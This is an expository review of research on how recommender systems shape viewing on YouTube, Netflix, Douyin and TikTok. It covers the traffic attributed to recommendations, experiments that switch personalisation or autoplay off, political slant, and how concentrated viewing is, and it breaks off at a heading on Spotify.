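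Portilla and colleagues modelled a viewer who picks at random from the top few recommendations, watches that video, and then picks again. They argue that when the list has only three to five videos, as on a small screen, the viewer tends to move towards more and more popular videos. The evidence for this is thin. The climb can continue among very popular videos only if the recommended videos' views, plotted against the current video's views on logarithmic scales, have a slope of at least 1. The fitted slopes barely meet this condition for lists of three videos (1.01) and four (1.02), and fall short for five (0.91). Real viewers also don't choose at random. Portilla and colleagues cite a finding that the top recommendation attracts 39 times as many clicks as the tenth.

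### Estimating the flow from daily view counts

In October 2015 Adele released "Hello", and the video got 28 million views in its first 24 hours. Views of five of her older videos jumped at the same time, including three that the "Hello" page did not directly recommend. *Estimating Attention Flow in Online Video Networks* (Wu, Rizoiu and Xie, 2019) uses this example to show how attention might spread through recommendation links. Fans may have clicked from "Hello" to one old song and then to another. They may also have heard about the new song and searched for the old ones.

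Wu and colleagues studied 60,740 music videos by 4,435 artists on Vevo, which distributes the major record companies' videos on YouTube. For 63 days in autumn 2018, they recorded each video's daily views and the videos that YouTube linked to it. Together, the videos got about 310 million views a day.

Sidebars differ from one viewer to another, so Wu and colleagues mostly used a list of relevant videos that was the same for everyone. YouTube supplied this list through its API, the interface that outside programs use to request data. The list was a reasonable guide to the sidebar that a viewer with no history would see. Its first video had a 34% chance of being first in that sidebar and an 84% chance of being among the first fifteen.

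Within a core group of videos, a viewer could get from any video to any other by clicking the links. On 1 October this core contained 23.1% of the videos and 82.6% of the views. Another 68.5% of the videos led into the core but could not be reached from it, and they had 12.7% of the views.

The size of the core depends on how many links the researchers count. They used the first fifteen videos on each list, but with the first fifty, the core grew to 77% of the videos and 99% of the views. Its size also changed from day to day, ranging from 11% to 30% of the videos over the nine weeks, because YouTube kept replacing links. A quarter of all links appeared on only one day, and 3% appeared every day.

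The core's large share of views also doesn't show that links made its videos popular. YouTube recommends videos partly because people watch them together, so a video can get links because it is popular, as well as gain views from those links. The number of links to a video was only moderately correlated with its views. "Zombie" by The Cranberries ranked third by number of links but 66th by views. Becky G's "Cuando Te Bese" got 2.4 million views a day with almost no links from the other videos in the dataset. Its viewers may have come from Spanish-language videos outside the dataset, or from somewhere other than sidebar recommendations. Other evidence on whether recommendations concentrate viewing appears later, in the discussion of which videos gain and lose.

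To estimate how many views the links supplied, Wu and colleagues removed short-lived links. They counted a link as present on a given day if it appeared on at least four of the seven days around that day, and used only links that passed this test throughout the nine weeks. They also excluded videos with fewer than 100 views a day, and linking videos with less than 1% of the views of the video they linked to. This left 52,758 links leading to 13,710 videos.

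Next they fitted an equation to each video's daily views:

predicted views today = Σ(α × the video's views on each of the past seven days) + Σ(β × today's views of each video that links to it)

The first sum represents continuing interest in the video itself. The second represents clicks from other videos, where each β, constrained to lie between 0 and 1, is an estimate of the share of a referrer's viewers who follow the link. Wu and colleagues chose the values of α and β that best predicted views during the first eight weeks, then tested them on the ninth. The estimated contribution of the network is the second sum divided by the total prediction.

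Suppose two videos link to a third. One has 2,000 views today and a β of 0.1, and the other has 500 views and a β of 0.2. The equation attributes 2,000 × 0.1 + 500 × 0.2 = 300 views to the links. If past interest predicts another 700, the network's contribution is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%.

For the average video in the study, the equation attributed an estimated 31.4% of views to links from other videos. Of those views, 86% came from videos by the same artist. With the links included, the predictions had about 10% less error than those of a neural network that used only each video's own past views.

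However, better predictions don't show that anyone clicked a link. When an artist appears on television, people may search for several of her songs on the same day. The equation would then attribute some of those views to links between the songs, and the high share from the same artist makes this a serious concern. Wu and colleagues checked how often the views of two videos moved together after removing trends and weekly patterns. The correlation was statistically significant for 50% of pairs with lasting links and 41% of pairs with short-lived links, but also for 22% of randomly chosen pairs with no link.

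The method can also miss real clicks. If the axe video sent exactly 200 people to the lamp video every day, the lamp video's past views would predict its future views well, and the equation might attribute few of those views to the link. The method also excludes the homepage, which Wu and colleagues treat as a place where viewing sessions begin, and links from outside the Vevo dataset. The 31.4% could therefore be too high or too low.

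Wu and colleagues' figure is slightly higher than the one from 2010. They suggest that recommendations may have become more effective or that music videos have more links between them. The difference is too small to need either explanation, given that the 2010 study used data on where views came from and the 2019 study inferred this from daily totals.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

People often credit YouTube's recommender with 70% of everything watched on the site. That figure had been published by August 2017, when the blog kottke.org attributed that much of the site's viewing to AI in *More than 70% of the time people spend watching videos on YouTube*. It became widely known in January 2018, when Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, repeated it at CES, a consumer electronics trade show.

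News outlets reported Mohan's remark differently. Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own* (2018) says that recommendations, as opposed to searches, drove 70% of watch time. CBS News' *CES* (2018) gives "more than 75 percent" of viewing time, but VideoNuze's copy of that story, *YouTube's AI is the puppet master over most of what you watch*, gives "more than 70 percent". Cheddar's *YouTube ventures into the golden age of TV* (2018) gives 70% of views rather than watch time. Since the 2017 post and most of the CES reports refer to time, YouTube probably meant 70% of watch time.

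Later figures that look independent seem to come from the same source. In WIRED's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop*, a former YouTube engineer wrote that people spend 700 million hours a day on recommended videos. That is exactly 70% of the billion hours a day that YouTube reported at the time, and Quartz's *YouTube's recommendations drive 70% of what we watch* applies Mohan's percentage to the same total. The engineer worked on the recommender in 2010 and 2011, so the number probably doesn't come from that work.

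The 70% and the academic estimates measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Zhou and colleagues counted views that came through related-video links. Mohan's figure is based on minutes watched and covers recommendations more broadly, apparently including the homepage, which had become far more important since 2010. His remark doesn't make clear whether the figure includes cases such as a new video from a subscribed channel that the viewer happens to click on the homepage.

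YouTube's 2021 blog post ranks recommendations above both subscriptions and search but gives no percentage. EMARKETER's *YouTube discovery rises as shorter attention cuts ad potential* tells advertisers that most people find videos because YouTube promotes them, a claim that would be true at 55% as well as at 70%. The old 70% figure still circulates. The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Explains*, for example, gives it in the present tense without a date.

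Cassillo (2026) reports in *Tube Trends* that Shorts took over 75% of YouTube's views in 2025, though not necessarily most of its watch time. This makes the difference between views and minutes much more important than it was in 2017. For example, if 75 of every 100 views were Shorts watched for half a minute each, and the other 25 were longer videos watched for ten minutes each, Shorts would make up 75% of the views but only 13% of the time. If nearly all the Shorts views came from the feed and half the longer views came from recommendations, recommendations, including the feed, would account for about 87% of views but only about 57% of watch time. Anyone quoting a current percentage would therefore need to specify whether it measures views or watch time.

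### Why a traffic source is not a cause

At CES, Mohan also said that the average mobile session lasted more than an hour "because of what our recommendations engines are putting in front of you". The 70% figure cannot support this causal claim, because YouTube's records don't show what viewers would have done without the recommendations.

The three-video example makes the problem concrete. Suppose YouTube removes the link from video 1 to video 2. According to the propagation model, video 2 loses 100 views. But suppose that 60 of the people who clicked the link already knew about video 2 and would have searched for it. Then the removal costs video 2 only 40 views:

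| | Link in place | Link removed, nobody searches | Link removed, 60 people search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video 2 | 200 | 100 | 160 |
| Video 3 | 40 | 20 | 32 |

The link's effect on video 3 also falls, from 20 views to 8. The records would look the same whether or not those 60 people would have searched without the link. Every click on the link would appear as a view from a related video, so the model would estimate the same P. More data of the same kind would make that estimate more accurate but wouldn't show how many people would have searched.

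The correlated demand that Sharma and colleagues described on Amazon can also inflate the homepage's share of views. If Ruth opens YouTube to watch her Spanish teacher's new lesson and finds it at the top of the homepage, she will click on it there. That view counts toward the homepage's share, even though she would have searched for the lesson if it hadn't been there.

Wu and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they ask which artists would lose most if YouTube turned off its recommendations. They use their equation to estimate how many views come from links, subtract those views, and rank the artists again. By this estimate, the links raise 70 artists, many of them in hip hop and indie music, well above others of similar popularity. The rapper J-Kwon rises by as much as 26 percentile points. But the estimate is right only if all the views attributed to links would disappear and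 everything else would stay the same. An artist whose fans would search for the videos instead would lose much less than estimated.

Neither 30% nor 70% measures how much viewing would disappear without recommendations. In Ruth's hypothetical evening, 70 of her 100 minutes came through recommendations, but the recommendations added only 20 minutes to her viewing. Measuring how much recommendations add requires experiments that change what people are offered.

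### What outsiders can no longer measure

Even the descriptive measurements would be hard to repeat now. In 2010 researchers could collect data on a video's top referrers from YouTube. Today YouTube shows a video's traffic sources to its owner and shows everyone else little more than its total views. An owner can see which videos send viewers to her own, but she can't see the injected views of those videos, so she can't trace the traffic back any further.

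The data Wu and colleagues used have also become harder to get. YouTube no longer gives the public a history of each video's daily views. Researchers can build one by recording a video's total views every day, but they can't recover the daily views from before they started. In August 2023 YouTube also removed the list of related videos from its API. Researchers can still collect sidebar recommendations with automated accounts or from volunteers' browsers, but this only shows what YouTube recommended, not how many people across the site clicked on it.

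The link model also fits less of YouTube than it used to. A sidebar gives each video a visible set of links, and a logged-out visitor can record one version of it. The Shorts feed chooses the next clip for a particular viewer, so there is no public list of links between clips. Since most views now come from Shorts, a new crawl of sidebars would miss most of the traffic even if YouTube restored everything researchers had in 2018. Topping (2026), in *What we know and don’t know about YouTube*, complains about the same lack of transparency on behalf of the television industry, which competes with YouTube for viewers and wants to know what they do there.

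## What happens to viewing when the recommendations are changed

The most detailed public estimate of how much viewing a recommender adds comes from Netflix. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) uses 35 days of viewing records from about 2 million US members in early 2025 to estimate how often they would have watched something if a simpler system had filled their homepages.

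### Separating a title's appeal from its promotion

Netflix recommends thrillers to people who already like them, so correlated demand is a problem here too. Zielnicki and colleagues therefore split a title's attraction into its appeal to a member, which depends on what that member has watched before, and a recommendation bonus, which counts only when the title is on the member's homepage. The bonus varies by title and by whether the title appears in the large banner at the top, among the first 25 titles or among the first 100.

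score = appeal to this member + recommendation bonus

The model then turns the scores into probabilities:

chance of watching title j today = e^(score of j) / (1 + Σ e^(score of each title))

The 1 stands for watching nothing on Netflix that day. As an invented example, suppose Netflix has only two titles, each with an appeal of −2 for a certain member, and recommending title A gives it a bonus of 1.

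| | Neither recommended | A recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Watches A | 10.7% | 24.5% |
| Watches B | 10.7% | 9.0% |
| Watches nothing | 78.7% | 66.5% |

The member's chance of watching title A rises by about 14 percentage points. About 12 of those points come from days when the member would have watched nothing, and the rest come from days when they would have watched B. Viewing on Netflix as a whole therefore rises less than viewing of A. For a member who watches something nearly every day, most of the increase for A would come from other titles.

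Estimating the bonus requires comparing similar members, some of whom saw a title on their homepage while others didn't. This is possible because Netflix's recommender shows some titles partly at random to learn how people respond. The method assumes that chance explains who saw a title, once the model has accounted for everything the recommender knew about each member.

Zielnicki and colleagues tested the model's predictions with an experiment. For five weeks, each of eight groups of about a million members saw more of one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and less of everything else. They then worked out where the lost viewing went. For example, if the demoted titles lost 1,000 plays and one promoted series gained 50, 5% of the lost plays went to that series. The model's predicted percentages had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results.

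That is good evidence about the effects of small changes. The experiment altered members' homepages about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, whereas replacing the recommender would change nearly every suggestion. The effect on viewing may not be proportional to the number of recommendations changed. On a Chinese short-video app, a sleep-reminder campaign that changed at most one recommendation in 400 raised total use by about 2%, according to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

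### What Netflix would lose

The researchers used the model to simulate three replacements for the current recommender. They measured engagement as the chance that a member watches anything on a given day.

| Replacement | What members would see | Change in engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Titles picked by chance | −16% |
| Popularity | The most-watched titles, the same for everyone | −12% |
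| Matrix factorisation | Titles matched to each member by an older method | −4% |

After a 12% fall, a member who now watches on 50 days out of 100 would watch on 44. Matrix factorisation describes each member and each title with a short list of numbers learned from past viewing, and recommends the titles that fit the member best. Netflix used a similar method about ten years ago. Switching to it instead of a popularity list would avoid two-thirds of the loss, so most of the benefit of personalisation was already available then. The simulation used a basic, untuned version, and a better one might have come closer to the current system.

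Both the popularity list and matrix factorisation would concentrate viewing on fewer titles. The sum of the squared viewing shares, a standard index of concentration, would rise by 42.5% with the popularity list and by 37.5% with matrix factorisation.

In all three simulations, members can still search and use the "continue watching" row to carry on with a series, so the figures don't estimate what would happen if Netflix removed recommendations altogether. Engagement is also measured in days, not minutes, so it stays the same if good recommendations persuade a member to watch three films in an evening instead of one. Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low for another reason. The bonus partly reflects members' trust in the current recommendations, and members would trust random ones less.

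Even so, the estimates are far below the share of viewing that comes through recommendations. Netflix's homepage recommendations account for 80% of viewing hours, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026). The estimates are in days rather than hours, but a gap like this would arise if people would have watched much of what was recommended anyway.

Zielnicki and colleagues also estimate how much of a recommended title's success comes from showing it to the right people. The following numbers are invented, but their proportions are almost the same as in the study.

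| Viewers of a title per 1,000 members | Without a recommendation | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Average members | 1 | 3 |
| Members Netflix chooses | 16 | 30 |

In the example, 30 of the chosen members watch the title when they see it recommended, compared with 1 of the average members who don't see the recommendation. Of the 29 extra viewers, 15 are due to the chosen members being more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 2 are due to the effect a recommendation has on average members, and the remaining 12 to the chosen members responding more strongly than average. In the study, these three parts make up 51.3%, 6.8% and 41.9% of the difference. In the example, 16 of the 30 viewers would have watched the title without the recommendation.

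Five of the paper's six authors worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the data are private. The paper does avoid the most flattering conclusion by making no claim about whether the extra viewing leaves members better off.

The percentages don't carry over to YouTube. Netflix offered about 7,000 titles in the United States, all of which it had paid for, and even one picked at random was a finished film or series. A random YouTube upload could be unedited holiday footage in a language the viewer doesn't speak, so random recommendations would probably reduce viewing more on YouTube. But many people come to YouTube to search for something specific, and a worse homepage wouldn't stop them.

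### Trials that switch personalisation off

A more direct approach is to ask people to use a service without personalisation. Researchers have done this several times on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, but have published few details of their findings.

The first trial ran from May to July 2022 with students and members of the public, according to its registration, *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022). One group logged out of their accounts so that Douyin could not personalise their feeds, and another stopped using Douyin. The results come from the abstract of a talk, *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022). After four weeks, the people who had logged out used Douyin less than the control group. They also said that they worked or studied more efficiently, and they had a lower opinion of Douyin. The people who had stopped using Douyin showed no significant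 change in use afterwards, and their mental health was worse. Neither group changed in cognitive ability or in how polarised their opinions were.

The abstract gives no effect sizes, and a full paper does not appear to be public. It is also unclear why the first group still used Douyin less once they could log in again. They may have lost the habit, or Douyin may have recommended worse videos to them because it had four weeks less information about them.

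A second trial may help settle this, because its final survey includes a question about whether the recommendations got worse after the first month. Gao (2025) registered the plan as *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*, with 750 people in three groups of 250 and treatment from 9 December 2024 to 5 January 2025. The registry lists no results.

In *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, by Gao, Gao and colleagues, participants upload screenshots of their phones' weekly screen-time reports, and a program checks eight times a day whether people in the treatment groups are logged in. Those who follow their instructions get an extra 10 yuan a week. Because the screenshots cover other apps too, the researchers can see whether people who use Douyin less move to another short-video app. The main weakness is that logging out not only stops personalisation but also cuts people off from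 the accounts they follow and from friends' messages, so a fall in use could have several causes.

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, Gong, Li and Zhang (2025) had students turn off personalised recommendations in their short-video apps to test the effect on patience. Economists usually measure patience by asking how much money people would leave until a later date in return for a bonus. The researchers planned a laboratory experiment with about 300 students and a four-week field experiment with about 200. Students who turned off the recommendations became more patient, and the whole effect came from men.

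This result calls for caution. Gong and colleagues registered the trial in May 2025, two years after it ended, so the registration can't show that they had planned in advance to compare men with women. That matters because researchers who compare enough subgroups will eventually find a difference by chance. Gong and colleagues' summary also gives no effect size.

In *For you vs. for everyone*, 88 people used their normal TikTok feed for one week and a less personalised one the next, and sent in screenshots of their usage. In the second week they opened TikTok less often and spent less time on it. They reported enjoying it less but having more control over their use. Everyone had the normal feed first, so some of the change could have come from two weeks of answering daily surveys about TikTok.

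Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What TikTok Personalization Reveals About Human-AI Interaction*, ran a two-week field experiment with 612 people in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Turning personalisation off reduced problematic use, meaning use that people struggle to control, but had no measurable effect on mental health or on hostility between political camps.

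These trials all suggest that removing personalisation reduces use or makes it less troublesome. But enjoyment also fell, so people may spend more time on a personalised feed partly because they like it more.

The closest equivalent on YouTube itself is a browser-extension study at MIT. *The Long-Term Effects of Personalization* describes a plan to follow 500 US participants for three months. The extension randomly assigns each person to keep their normal recommendations or to have some replaced with the generic ones a logged-out visitor would see. It records both the personalised and the generic list on every visit, so the researchers can test whether replacing more of the recommendations has a larger effect.

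This design isolates personalisation much better than logging out does, because participants keep their subscriptions and everything else about their accounts. It would also test whether generic recommendations push people towards popular videos. But the researchers don't appear to have published any results, and MIT CSAIL's project page, *The Personalization Experiment*, describes only what the extension does. Like other browser extensions, this one would miss viewing in apps.

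### Turning autoplay off

Autoplay starts the next video without a click, but it doesn't change which video comes next. With autoplay off, Ruth would have had to click on the lamp restoration video to watch it.

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested the effect of turning off autoplay with 76 fairly heavy Netflix users in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to turn it off for 10 to 17 days and used a browser extension to check that they kept it off. Afterwards, the participants requested their viewing records from Netflix and shared them with the researchers. The records included six months of earlier viewing for comparison.

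Without autoplay, people watched 21 fewer minutes a day on average, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter. The gap between one programme and the next grew by about 24 seconds. Even ten such gaps add up to only four minutes, too little to explain the lost time, so people must have stopped earlier. The time between sessions didn't change, so there is no sign that people came back sooner to make up for shorter sessions.

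The effect is large, but the sample was small and the participants knew which setting they had. Many of them also shared their accounts, on average with two other people, so some of the recorded viewing was by other people. People may also find it easier to stop watching on YouTube, where the next video is often one they have never heard of, than on Netflix, which usually plays the next episode of a series they have already chosen to follow.

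Changing recommendations can also affect how people move around a site. In *WatchLens* (2026), researchers built an experimental video site with 1,000 popular short videos and gave two groups different recommendations on the viewing page. People whose recommendations favoured variety went back to the main feed more often, but they were about as likely as the other group to leave the site.

### Playing news in the background

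The studies so far are about how much people watch. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) tested whether changing the recommendations changes what people watch. They couldn't alter YouTube's ranking system, so they altered the viewing history it learns from.

Researchers first tested how watching news changes recommendations with 8,600 automated accounts, which replayed the viewing histories of 215 real people and then watched different amounts of news. One extra news video raised the share of news in the recommendations to 1.27 times its earlier level, and 20 raised it to 2.9 times. For real users, whose histories keep growing, the researchers chose one news video every ten minutes.

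The researchers then recruited 2,142 American adults who used YouTube more than once a week and asked them to install a browser extension for four weeks. In the first week, the extension only recorded what YouTube recommended and what people watched. In the second and third weeks, it played news videos in a hidden tab for one group whenever their browser was open. The videos came from 39 news organisations that an outside ratings company had judged reliable. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning channel, two from centrist channels and one from a right-leaning channel. A second group saw banners on YouTube about the benefits of following the news, with a button that led to YouTube's news section. A control group saw no changes.

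| Share of news | Recommended, week 1 | Recommended, weeks 2–3 | Watched, week 1 | Watched, weeks 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News played in background | 7.9% | 16.4% | 4.5% | 18.7% |
| Banners | 8.9% | 7.7% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Control | 8.3% | 7.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Yu and colleagues estimate that the hidden videos led people to watch one more news video each day they used YouTube. In the first week, they had averaged about 0.4 news videos per day of use.

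The fourth week gives cleaner evidence because the extension had stopped playing videos by then. News still made up 19% of the first group's recommendations, but fell to 8.7% of what they watched. They watched about one more news video every four active days than the control group. Yu and colleagues suggest that viewing fell because the last week coincided with Christmas or New Year for most participants. They calculate that the effect during treatment would add 369 news videos over a year if it lasted. The fourth-week effect would add about 91.

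The banners had no detectable effect on viewing. Only 12.7% of the people who saw them clicked the news button. Before the experiment, participants rated the importance of following news and politics at 4.05 out of 5 on average, so most of them already agreed with the banners' message that it was important. Although they said they valued news, they watched more of it only when YouTube showed them more of it.

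Yu and colleagues also conclude that recommendations affect viewers more than viewers affect recommendations. When news recommendations rose by one percentage point on one day, news viewing rose by 0.16 points the next day. A one-point rise in viewing was followed by a rise of only 0.02 points in recommendations. Their conclusion may be right, but a single day's viewing is a tiny part of a viewer's long history, so YouTube would have little reason to change its recommendations much in response.

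The background videos also made recommendations less one-sided. On a scale where positive numbers are conservative, the average slant of the news and political videos recommended to very conservative participants fell from 0.35 to 0.24. The slant of what they watched fell from 0.59 to 0.46, so they were still choosing videos well to the right of what YouTube recommended.

The extension didn't measurably reduce the time people spent on YouTube or the number of videos they watched. But companies care about changes in watch time as small as 0.04%, and an experiment of this size could easily miss a loss many times larger than that. The results therefore don't establish Yu and colleagues' claim that platforms could promote news without losing engagement.

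The analysis also covers only 1,188 of the 2,142 people, because the others had removed the extension or watched too little YouTube. This could distort the results if the treatment had driven people away, but the groups dropped out at similar rates, and more than half of those who removed the extension early did so before the treatment began. Looser rules for including people gave similar results.

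The experiment led people to watch more news, but within two weeks this had no measurable effect on their political participation, how well they judged true and false claims, or their hostility towards the other party.

### Slanted and balanced recommendations

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built their own video site, which gave them more control over what people saw. The site looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations, which they filtered by political leaning. They recruited 8,883 people for four experiments, one about gun control and three about the minimum wage.

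In the first three experiments, the researchers chose each participant's first video, and the participant then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four others. The balanced version offered two from each side of the debate. The slanted version offered three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other side. Participants had to watch at least 30 seconds of each video before skipping it, and spent an average of 23 minutes on the site.

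The slanted list would change what people watched even if they chose at random. Suppose someone starts with a liberal video and picks each subsequent video at random from the recommendations. The first pick has a 75% chance of being liberal. For the second pick, the chance is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%, because a person who first picked a conservative video now sees mostly conservative ones. The chance falls to 56% for the third pick and 53% for the fourth. The average over the four picks is about 62%, compared with 50% for the balanced list, so slanted recommendations would shift random choices by about 12 percentage points.

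Conservative participants shifted by 12 points towards conservative videos, the same shift that random clicking would have produced. Liberals shifted by only 6 points towards liberal ones. But with either list, both groups watched 4 to 5 points more from their own side than they would have by choosing at random.

In two cases the slanted recommendations also changed how long people stayed. Moderates in one minimum-wage experiment who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer with slanted recommendations. Moderates in the gun-control experiment who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner. Liu and colleagues suggest that their "moderates" leaned somewhat to the left, so a run of conservative videos may have made them stop watching. If so, one-sided recommendations keep people watching only when they favour the side the viewer already leans towards.

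The effects on opinions were much smaller. Liu and colleagues averaged answers to several policy questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Slanted recommendations made a statistically significant difference to this score in only two comparisons, both in the third experiment. The recommendations moved conservatives' scores by 0.03, and the scores of moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

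The null results are informative because the experiments were large enough to detect fairly modest changes. They had an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. A shift of 0.04 would occur if 16% of participants moved one step on every five-point question and everyone else stayed where they were. The experiments did detect some persuasion from the starting video. Among moderates with slanted recommendations, those who began with a conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative views than those who began with a liberal one.

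Participants in the fourth experiment could not choose what to watch, much like viewers using autoplay. They watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. Watching increasingly extreme videos had no detectable effect on their opinions.

The site differed from YouTube in ways that could affect the results. It didn't use people's viewing histories, and every video was about the same political issue. On YouTube, someone tired of arguments about the minimum wage can switch to another topic, which would reduce their exposure to those arguments. A person with a strong interest in the minimum wage might instead keep watching videos about it for months.

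### What short experiments can miss

Twenty-three minutes is long for this kind of research. Liu and colleagues reviewed ten years of similar experiments in the journal that published theirs, and half of those experiments exposed people to persuasive material for 101 seconds or less. But twenty-three minutes is short compared with the years many people spend on YouTube. Suppose an evening of slanted videos moved someone's score by 0.01, a shift these experiments would probably have missed. Twenty such evenings would move the score by 0.2 if the shifts added up, but would leave it almost unchanged if each shift wore off by the next morning. An experiment with a single session can't show which of these happens.

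A short experiment could overstate or understate the lasting effect of changed recommendations on viewing time. If YouTube replaced a viewer's recommendations with generic ones, she might watch less in the first week. By the third month, she might have subscribed to more channels and be watching as much as before, so the early result would overstate the loss. Or she might gradually stop opening YouTube because it no longer suggested anything she liked, and the early result would understate the loss.

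Video makers also adapt to changes in recommendations, but the experiments by Yu and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues changed what only a few thousand people saw, too few to give anyone a reason to make different videos. If YouTube doubled its news recommendations for everyone, more people would start making news videos, and some of them would probably be less reliable than the 39 organisations in the experiment.

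Academics will find it hard to run much larger trials. Liu and colleagues had difficulty recruiting enough people even for a single session, and they doubt that controlled experiments will ever detect effects much smaller than the ones they looked for. Platforms can enroll far more people. Netflix divided about 8 million members among eight groups to test its model.

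## Which videos gain and which lose

When YouTube puts a video on a viewer's homepage, another video loses that place. Over billions of impressions, these choices help decide which videos find an audience. Economists have argued for about twenty years over whether recommenders favour hits or obscure titles.

Recommenders help popular videos in some ways and niche videos in others. They learn from viewing data, and popular videos produce far more of it, so a recommender can predict their appeal more reliably and tends to suggest them when it has little other information. Researchers call this tendency popularity bias. But a recommender that can tell viewers apart can also find the few people who would enjoy a video about axes, which a chart of the most-watched videos can't do.

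### Why hits win when data is scarce

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* contains a simple model of these two forces. The recommender scores each title by its general appeal, plus an estimate of how much more this viewer likes it than other people do. The estimate is unreliable when there is little data, so the recommender multiplies it by a weight between 0 and 1:

score = general appeal + weight × estimated personal taste

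In a simplified version, the weight is d/(1 + d), where d is the amount of usable information about the title. That amount grows as more people watch the title and as the technology improves, since a better recommender extracts more information from the same data.

Suppose a viewer would get 2 units of enjoyment from a hit and 3 from either a moderately popular title or a niche one. The weaker recommender has a d of 0.5 for the moderately popular title and 0.1 for the niche one. The better recommender's d is three times as high for both.

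| Title | General appeal | Personal taste | Score, weaker recommender | Score, better recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Moderately popular | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 2.20 |
| Niche | −1 | 4 | −0.64 | −0.08 |

The weaker recommender shows her the hit, while the better one shows her the moderately popular title, which she enjoys more. She would like the niche title just as much, but it would outscore the hit only if d rose above 3, thirty times its starting value. The model therefore predicts that improving the recommender helps moderately popular titles first.

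### Measuring concentration and diversity

The simplest measure of concentration is the top titles' share of views. Another is the sum of squared shares used in the Netflix simulations, which economists call the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They also use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every title gets the same number of views and approaches 1 when one title gets nearly all of them.

None of these describes what any one person watches. For that, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, use Shannon entropy:

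diversity within one person's viewing = −Σ s ln s

Here s is the share of the person's viewing in each category. The result is 0 for someone who watches a single category and rises as viewing spreads more evenly over more categories.

Their measure of diversity across viewers compares each person's mix of categories with the average mix. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two mixes match and 0 when they have nothing in common:

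diversity across viewers = average of (1 − cosine similarity)²

Suppose Ruth and four other people each watch four videos. With a popularity list, they all watch the same two comedy videos and two sports videos. With personalised recommendations, Ruth watches four restoration videos and the others each watch four videos on a different subject (comedy, sport, cooking or history), so no two people watch the same video.

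| Measure | Popularity list | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Share of views held by the top four videos | 100% | 20% |
| Diversity within each person's viewing | 0.69 | 0 |
| Diversity across viewers | 0 | 0.31 |

Each person now watches a narrower range of videos, while the group as a whole watches a wider range. (The 0.31 comes from a cosine similarity of 0.447 between each person's mix and the average.) Personalisation therefore appears to reduce diversity if you look only at Ruth's history, and to increase it if you look only at the site's totals.

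Holtz and colleagues also give an example of the reverse. Four people each start out consuming a different item, A, B, C or D. A recommender then leads all of them to consume both A and B. Each person now consumes a wider variety of items, but A and B's combined share of consumption has risen from half to all of it.

How concentrated viewing looks can also depend on whether you count titles or categories. If five people each watched a different set of axe restoration videos, no single video would dominate, but the group would be watching only one kind of video.

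### Netflix moves viewing away from its biggest hits

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* tests the model's predictions on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start. The other received every improvement Netflix released during the test, including twelve major ones. Engineers built separate models for particular homepage rows, gave the models new input data, trained some of them to predict several outcomes at once, and changed the weights on different predictions. The homepage design stayed the same.

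The researchers call the top 5% of titles by number of plays "superstars", the bottom half the "long tail", and everything in between the "middle-tail". With the updated recommender, superstars got a smaller share of both recommendations and plays, and the very biggest titles lost the most. Nearly all of what they lost went to the middle-tail, while the long tail's share hardly changed. The paper plots the sizes of these shifts and gives exact figures for overall concentration and for viewing:

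| Outcome | Change with the updated recommender |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations (Herfindahl–Hirschman index) | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays (same index) | −1.2% |
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Share of sessions that began with a recommended title | +0.5% |

The hits lost very little. Because the index squares each title's share of plays, the biggest titles account for most of it. If their shares all fell by the same proportion, a 1.2% fall in the index would mean that each share fell by about 0.6%, so a hit with 10% of all plays would drop to 9.94%.

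Plays shifted less than recommendations did, probably because people can search for a famous series or continue one they have already started. Even so, members relied slightly more on recommendations than before. They also watched more in total, whereas viewing would have fallen if Netflix had reduced concentration simply by swapping its hits for titles nobody wanted.

It is less clear that members found better matches. They gave 0.57% more positive ratings and watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter. But both fell slightly as a proportion of what they played. The extra plays may have been of titles people were only mildly interested in and would otherwise have skipped. The researchers tried to separate those plays from the rest, but could not establish whether the newly recommended titles suited people better or worse.

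All six authors worked for Netflix during the project. The experiment also compares a mature recommender with only a slightly better version. The improvement raised days with a play by 0.21%, about a twentieth of the 4% that Netflix would lose by going back to its method of ten years ago, according to the Netflix value model. Two months of improvements can show which way concentration is moving, but not how concentrated viewing would be without a recommender.

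### Spotify listeners become narrower and less alike

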